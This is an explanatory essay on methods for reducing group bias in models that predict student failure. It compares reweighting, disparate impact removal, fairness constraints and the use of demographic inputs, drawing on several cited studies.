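Suppression, the simplest remedy, removes a trait such as sex from the inputs. Disparate impact removal goes further and changes the other inputs so that their distributions match across groups. If the median earlier mark is 65 in group A and 55 in group B, it might change both medians to 60. Students keep their rank within their group, but everyone in group B looks stronger than their marks suggest. As with reweighting, this protects students who would have passed but can hide those who are struggling.

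Opoku and colleagues tested suppression, reweighting and disparate impact removal on logistic regression and XGBoost, using nine inputs such as average score, clicks and completed assessments. Without any remedy, logistic regression identified 70% of the students who failed or withdrew and 79% of those who passed. The researchers then compared how often it identified students correctly across groups defined by sex, age, deprivation and disability. Disparate impact removal narrowed the gaps by sex, age and disability, and suppression narrowed the gap by deprivation. Most methods had a balanced accuracy of around 0.78, so improving fairness reduced accuracy only slightly.

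These results seem to describe students who pass rather than those at risk. Opoku and colleagues stress that a model should find at-risk students equally often in every group, but they appear to have treated passing as the positive outcome. If so, the narrower gaps mean that the model identified passing students at more similar rates across groups, and students at risk may have gained or lost. The study also presents the best remedy for each trait, chosen after seeing the results, which makes the remedies look more reliable than they are.

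### Fair predictions that are close to guesses

A smaller gap means little if the model's predictions no longer distinguish between students, as happened when AdaFair was used for law students. Lin and Stinar (2026), in *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation*, tested four ways of changing the training data to reduce gender bias in predicting who would pass a course. They used a random forest and four datasets of 145 to 714 students. The table gives the results for two courses in Portuguese schools, including the gap between the shares of male and female students predicted to pass. Fair-SMOTE is a version of SMOTE that balances groups as well as outcomes.

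| Method | Mathematics: AUC | Mathematics: gap | Portuguese: AUC | Portuguese: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 27 points | 0.63 | 9 points |
| Reweighting | 0.61 | 4 | 0.63 | 1 |
| SMOTE | 0.63 | 32 | 0.65 | 14 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.64 | 24 | 0.58 | 10 |
| Disparate impact removal | 0.44 | 2 | 0.55 | 7, reversed |

Disparate impact removal almost closed the gap in mathematics, but the model then ranked students worse than chance. Reweighting looks best in both courses. In mathematics, it removed a large exaggeration of the men's lead, since their actual pass rate was only 7 percentage points higher than the women's. In Portuguese, the women's pass rate was 9 points higher, as the original model had predicted, so reweighting hid a real difference. A school using the reweighted model to find struggling students in Portuguese would probably overlook more of the men.

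In mathematics, SMOTE reduced bias on only one of Lin and Stinar's three measures and worsened the other two, although they write that all four methods reduced it. In a Harvard physics course, disparate impact removal raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.89. Such a large gain is hard to believe of a method that only blurs the inputs, and it suggests that information about the results leaked into the altered data. More usefully, the study found that methods that changed the data more did not make predictions fairer, so a school has no reason to prefer the more drastic method.

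An earlier study, *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models* (Stinar and Bosch, 2022), found that these methods can reduce accuracy. It used a database covering more than 5 million students to predict who would pass the Texas state tests, and combined three kinds of model with four remedies: disparate impact removal, reweighting and two methods that change the predictions afterward. Fairness improved by 22% on average, but the models' AUCs fell from 0.58–0.62, which was already low, to 0.38–0.53, and seven of the twelve combinations ranked students worse than chance.

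The average also hides opposite effects. Reweighting cut the gap in predicted pass rates from 62 points to 11 for the random forest, but raised it from 11 to 29 for logistic regression. Stinar and Bosch warn that the remedy itself may cause some students to miss help they need and others to get help they don't need. With AUCs near 0.5, this is almost certain, though they did not count the students affected. Their version of disparate impact removal also moved some students recorded as female into the Asian group, because each record held only one demographic label. The method should do less damage with ordinary school records.

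### A remedy for one group can harm another

Rzepka and colleagues give the clearest comparison of gains across groups. They studied a website where pupils practice German spelling, mostly as homework. After each sentence, three kinds of model predicted whether the pupil would quit the session. The training data covered more than 181,000 sessions, and 2,749 users had answered a survey about their background. They compared groups by sex, parents' education, first language and number of books at home, and called a gap above 5 points unfair.

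| Remedy | Sex | Parents' education | First language | Books at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling the smaller group | Little change | Mixed | Worse | Worse |
| A separate model for each group | Much better | Much worse | Much worse | Much worse |
| Tuning the models' settings | Better | Much better | Much better | Much worse |

Separate models for boys and girls removed every unfair gap between them without losing accuracy. Separate models by parents' education and first language did the opposite, and those for the disadvantaged groups were less accurate than the others. Group size probably explains part of this. The survey had almost equal numbers of boys and girls, but only 464 pupils with no parent who had a high school diploma, against 1,206 with at least one parent who had one.

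Tuning the settings worked for three of the four traits, but partly by lowering accuracy for everyone. The neural network's accuracy fell from 87% to below 80% in the versions that were fairest for parents' education and first language. Nothing worked for pupils with few books at home. The gap between their false alarm rate and that of pupils with many books had been up to 21 points, and it reached 33 after oversampling. These figures are uncertain because only 149 pupils reported fewer than ten books, but a school could easily worsen predictions for such a group while fixing a gap between boys and girls.

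The researchers corrected bias on one trait at a time and acknowledge that a real system would have to be fair on all of them at once. They also did not compare pupils by spelling ability, so a remedy that made predictions worse overall for pupils with few books at home might have helped the struggling spellers among them, or harmed them more than average.

To find out whether a remedy helps the worse-off group, a researcher would only need to report both error rates for each group before and after the remedy, and repeat this for students with low, middle and high earlier marks. The worse-off group has gained if the gap narrows because the model now finds more of that group's struggling students, but if the gap narrows because the model misses more students in other groups, the remedy has harmed those students without helping the worse-off group.

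### Fairness built into training

A fairness constraint works during training. An ordinary model minimizes its average error. A constrained model minimizes

average error + λ × gap between the groups,

where a larger λ forces a smaller gap. Everything depends on which gap the designer chooses. If it is the gap in students flagged, the college in the first example must flag equal shares of two groups although one fails four times as often. A gap in false negative rates fits an early warning system better. Even then, the model can close it by finding fewer students in the better-served group, unless the designer forbids this.

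Adversarial training adds a second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict each student's group from the first model's predictions. The first model is trained to predict results while making the adversary fail. If the adversary receives only the predictions, successful training gives both groups the same distribution of predicted risk, even if their real failure rates differ. If it also receives the actual results, successful training gives students with the same result similar predictions across groups, which is close to equalized odds.

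Evidence on adversarial training in education is scarce. Cheng and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Hu and Rangwala used ten years of data on five majors at George Mason University to compare their own method with an adversarial method and three others. Their method trains a separate classifier for each sex and penalizes differences in the prediction when a student's recorded sex is changed. It reduced bias while staying fairly accurate.

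Outside education, Asiaee and Aryan measured how much accuracy a model loses under a fairness constraint. On US census data, their model predicted who earned more than $50,000 and was right 83.1% of the time. When they required it to predict high incomes equally often for men and women, accuracy fell to 78.5%. Because men's and women's incomes differed in the data, this requirement was bound to cause more mistakes.

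Sometimes a fairness constraint seems to make a model more accurate. In one of Asiaee and Aryan's tests, women made up 5% of the training data but half of the people the model was used on. The constrained model was right 76.2% of the time and the unconstrained one 74.8%. Asiaee and Aryan argue that the constraint had accidentally made up for the shortage of women in the training data. Once they corrected for that shortage directly, the unconstrained model reached 77.5%, 1.3 points higher than the constrained one.

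The reasoning is sound, but the example is doubtful. In another test with the same dataset and number of people, women made up only 1% of the training data, yet the uncorrected model was right 82.3% of the time. It's hard to see why training on a smaller share of women would make the model much more accurate.

### Matching the students the model will score

Correction to the target population reweights each group so that the training data match the students the school will score. If evening students are 10% of the old records but will be half of next year's intake, full correction gives them half the total weight. This helps only if the new students in each group resemble the earlier ones in that group, and if the groups need different predictions.

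Full correction can overdo it. When a group has few records, heavy weights make the model depend on a handful of students. Asiaee and Aryan prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of weight that minimizes a bound on the error lies between the two mixes:

(1 − γ) × share in the target population + γ × share in the training data,

with γ between 0 and 1. It is larger when the minority has few records or when the groups are alike. In a simulation with 2,000 people, the minority was 10% of the training data and 50% of the target population. The best share was about 30%, which is a γ of 0.5.

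The gains in that simulation were small compared with the variation between runs. On the census data, where women made up only 1% of the 500 people used for training, full correction lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 81.3%, while the compromise raised it to 82.3%. A school should therefore choose γ by testing several values on students left out of training. It should also check the results for the larger group, since giving more weight to one group leaves less for the other.

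### Better information

New information can help the worse-off group without taking anything from the better-off one. In the first example, group A has 36 failing students among the 720 with a 5% risk. Suppose a first assignment shows that 60 of the 720 have a 35% risk, so 21 of them will fail. Flagging those 60 raises the share of group A's failing students found from 55% to 81%, and nobody in group B loses a tutor. Finding 21 more failing students by lowering group A's threshold would have required flagging about 420 more students.

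The new information has to be about what differs between students. Brookings points out that models often leave out campus climate and family support, because colleges don't collect such data or don't share it with the companies that build the models. It adds that college entrance exams predict performance better for White and Asian students than for Black and Hispanic students. A college that relies heavily on those scores could look for other inputs.

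An early report by the testing organization ACT describes a proposal by Gamache and Novick to choose a subset of the many possible predictors. The subset should predict nearly as well as the full set but relate to grades more similarly across groups. This approach needs no group-specific weights or thresholds. However, it may reduce accuracy somewhat, and a predictor that works differently in two groups may still be useful in both.

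Each student's learning rate in tutoring software is another example of this better information. Click data from an online platform can also help, except with students who have little recorded activity there.

### Should race and income be inputs?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should use race, sex or family income to predict results. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) reports that about half of the educational data mining papers that use demographic data use them as predictors. It also reports that PowerSchool, a large supplier of school software, uses demographic data in its risk predictions, while BrightBytes and Infinite Campus do not. This distinction is not clear-cut, since the Infinite Campus score in Nevada uses facts about students' home and economic circumstances.

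The argument for including group membership in a model is that students with the same record can have different chances of failing. Suppose students who work long hours have a 40% risk of failing and others have a 10% risk, but the college doesn't record working hours. In group A, a third of students work long hours, and in group B two-thirds do. The average risks are then 20% and 30%. If the groups are the same size, a model that ignores group membership predicts 25% for everyone and so underestimates group B's risk. Adding group membership corrects this, and more of the tutoring goes to group B.

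But it doesn't distinguish between students within group B. Those who don't work long hours get a prediction of 30% when their risk is 10%, which is less accurate than before, and those who do are still underestimated. Asking about working hours would give every student the right prediction, and their group would no longer matter.

The evidence is mixed on whether demographic data makes predictions more accurate. Baker and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which models that used race predicted college grades substantially better, and a 2020 study by Yu and colleagues in which demographic data made grade predictions worse. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) added sex, minority status, first-generation college status, and high financial need to a model that already had academic and enrollment records.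 Neither accuracy nor fairness changed significantly. For students on campus, the model was right 84% of the time but found only 54% of the dropouts.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the other inputs, since Yu and colleagues' studies had many more of them. That fits the example, in which the group stops mattering once the college knows who works long hours. Other inputs can carry the same information as race, which also explains why removing it did little in the statistics course studied by Cheng and colleagues.

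Yu and colleagues nevertheless favor including these traits. They argue that a model should reflect unequal conditions in society, and that deliberately leaving race out can amount to a "colorblind" ideology that preserves the status quo. Baker and colleagues reply that demographic data should be used to check whether a model is fair, not to make its predictions, because a school can't change a student's race, the model may reinforce past bias, and demographic categories are crude.

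The first reason is weaker than it seems, because a college can offer a tutor without changing the cause of a risk, and a risk score only identifies whom to contact, not how to help. The argument is stronger for inputs that a school can influence. Baker and colleagues contrast a pupil's home language, which a school can't change, with fluency in English, which it teaches. A model that uses fluency instead of home language will lower a pupil's predicted risk as the pupil's English improves.

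The danger of reinforcing bias is greatest when a score is used to deny students opportunities. If students in group B failed more often because the college treated them badly, a model that uses group membership will predict worse results for later students in that group. Leaving group membership out of the model doesn't fully prevent this, because grades may reflect the same treatment, but it at least keeps students from getting a worse prediction just for belonging to the group.

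For a school with good academic records, it seems better by default to use group membership to check the model's predictions but not to make them, because this reduces accuracy only slightly and avoids much legal trouble. The check helps only if the school acts on the results. In Virginia's community colleges, models without race overestimated how well Black students would do, so a college that left race out and never compared the groups would have given these students too little help. If better inputs aren't available, using group membership to offer extra help is defensible where the law allows it, but using it to deny a student a place is not.

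Checking which students a remedy helps also requires schools to hold demographic data. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) describe risks that collecting this data creates for individuals and whole communities. A school can reduce these risks by keeping the data apart from the prediction system and giving only the auditor access.

Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which developers use demographic data only during training, to give more weight to errors for some groups. The model then doesn't take race as an input, but race still affects how much each error counts. Like any other fairness constraint, this can make predictions less accurate for the better-served group.

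### Helping students without scoring them

A school can avoid unfair predictions by offering help to everyone. Whether this is better depends mainly on the cost of the help. In the first example, the original model flags 220 students, of whom 121 will fail. If each flagged student gets ten hours of tutoring, 1,210 of the 2,200 hours go to students who would otherwise fail. If the same hours are spread over all 1,000 students, each gets 2.2 hours, and those who would otherwise fail get only 352 hours between them. The scores are worth using here, even though 39 students who will fail get no tutoring.

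The tradeoff is different for a deadline reminder or a clearer first assignment, because reaching 1,000 students takes hardly more work than reaching 220, and nobody gets labelled. The strongest students lose a minute reading a message they didn't need.

Schools can also respond to events instead of predictions, for example by calling every student who misses the first two assignments. Baker and colleagues describe an early system in Chicago that used only attendance, behavior and course performance in the first year of high school. Later machine-learning models predicted dropout considerably better, so a simple rule will overlook more students. But a teacher can see why the rule flagged a student and correct any errors in the record, which is much harder with a model that has hundreds of inputs.

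Helping whole groups or schools also doesn't require individual scores. Baker and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dee and Penner in which targeted support raised graduation rates among Black male students. Such a program can reach both strong and struggling students, and joining it doesn't imply that anyone expects the student to fail. Directing money to schools, as researchers proposed for Wisconsin, has the same advantage but misses weak students in strong schools. A college with few tutors could send reminders to everyone, call students who miss work, and use scores only to fill the remaining tutoring places.
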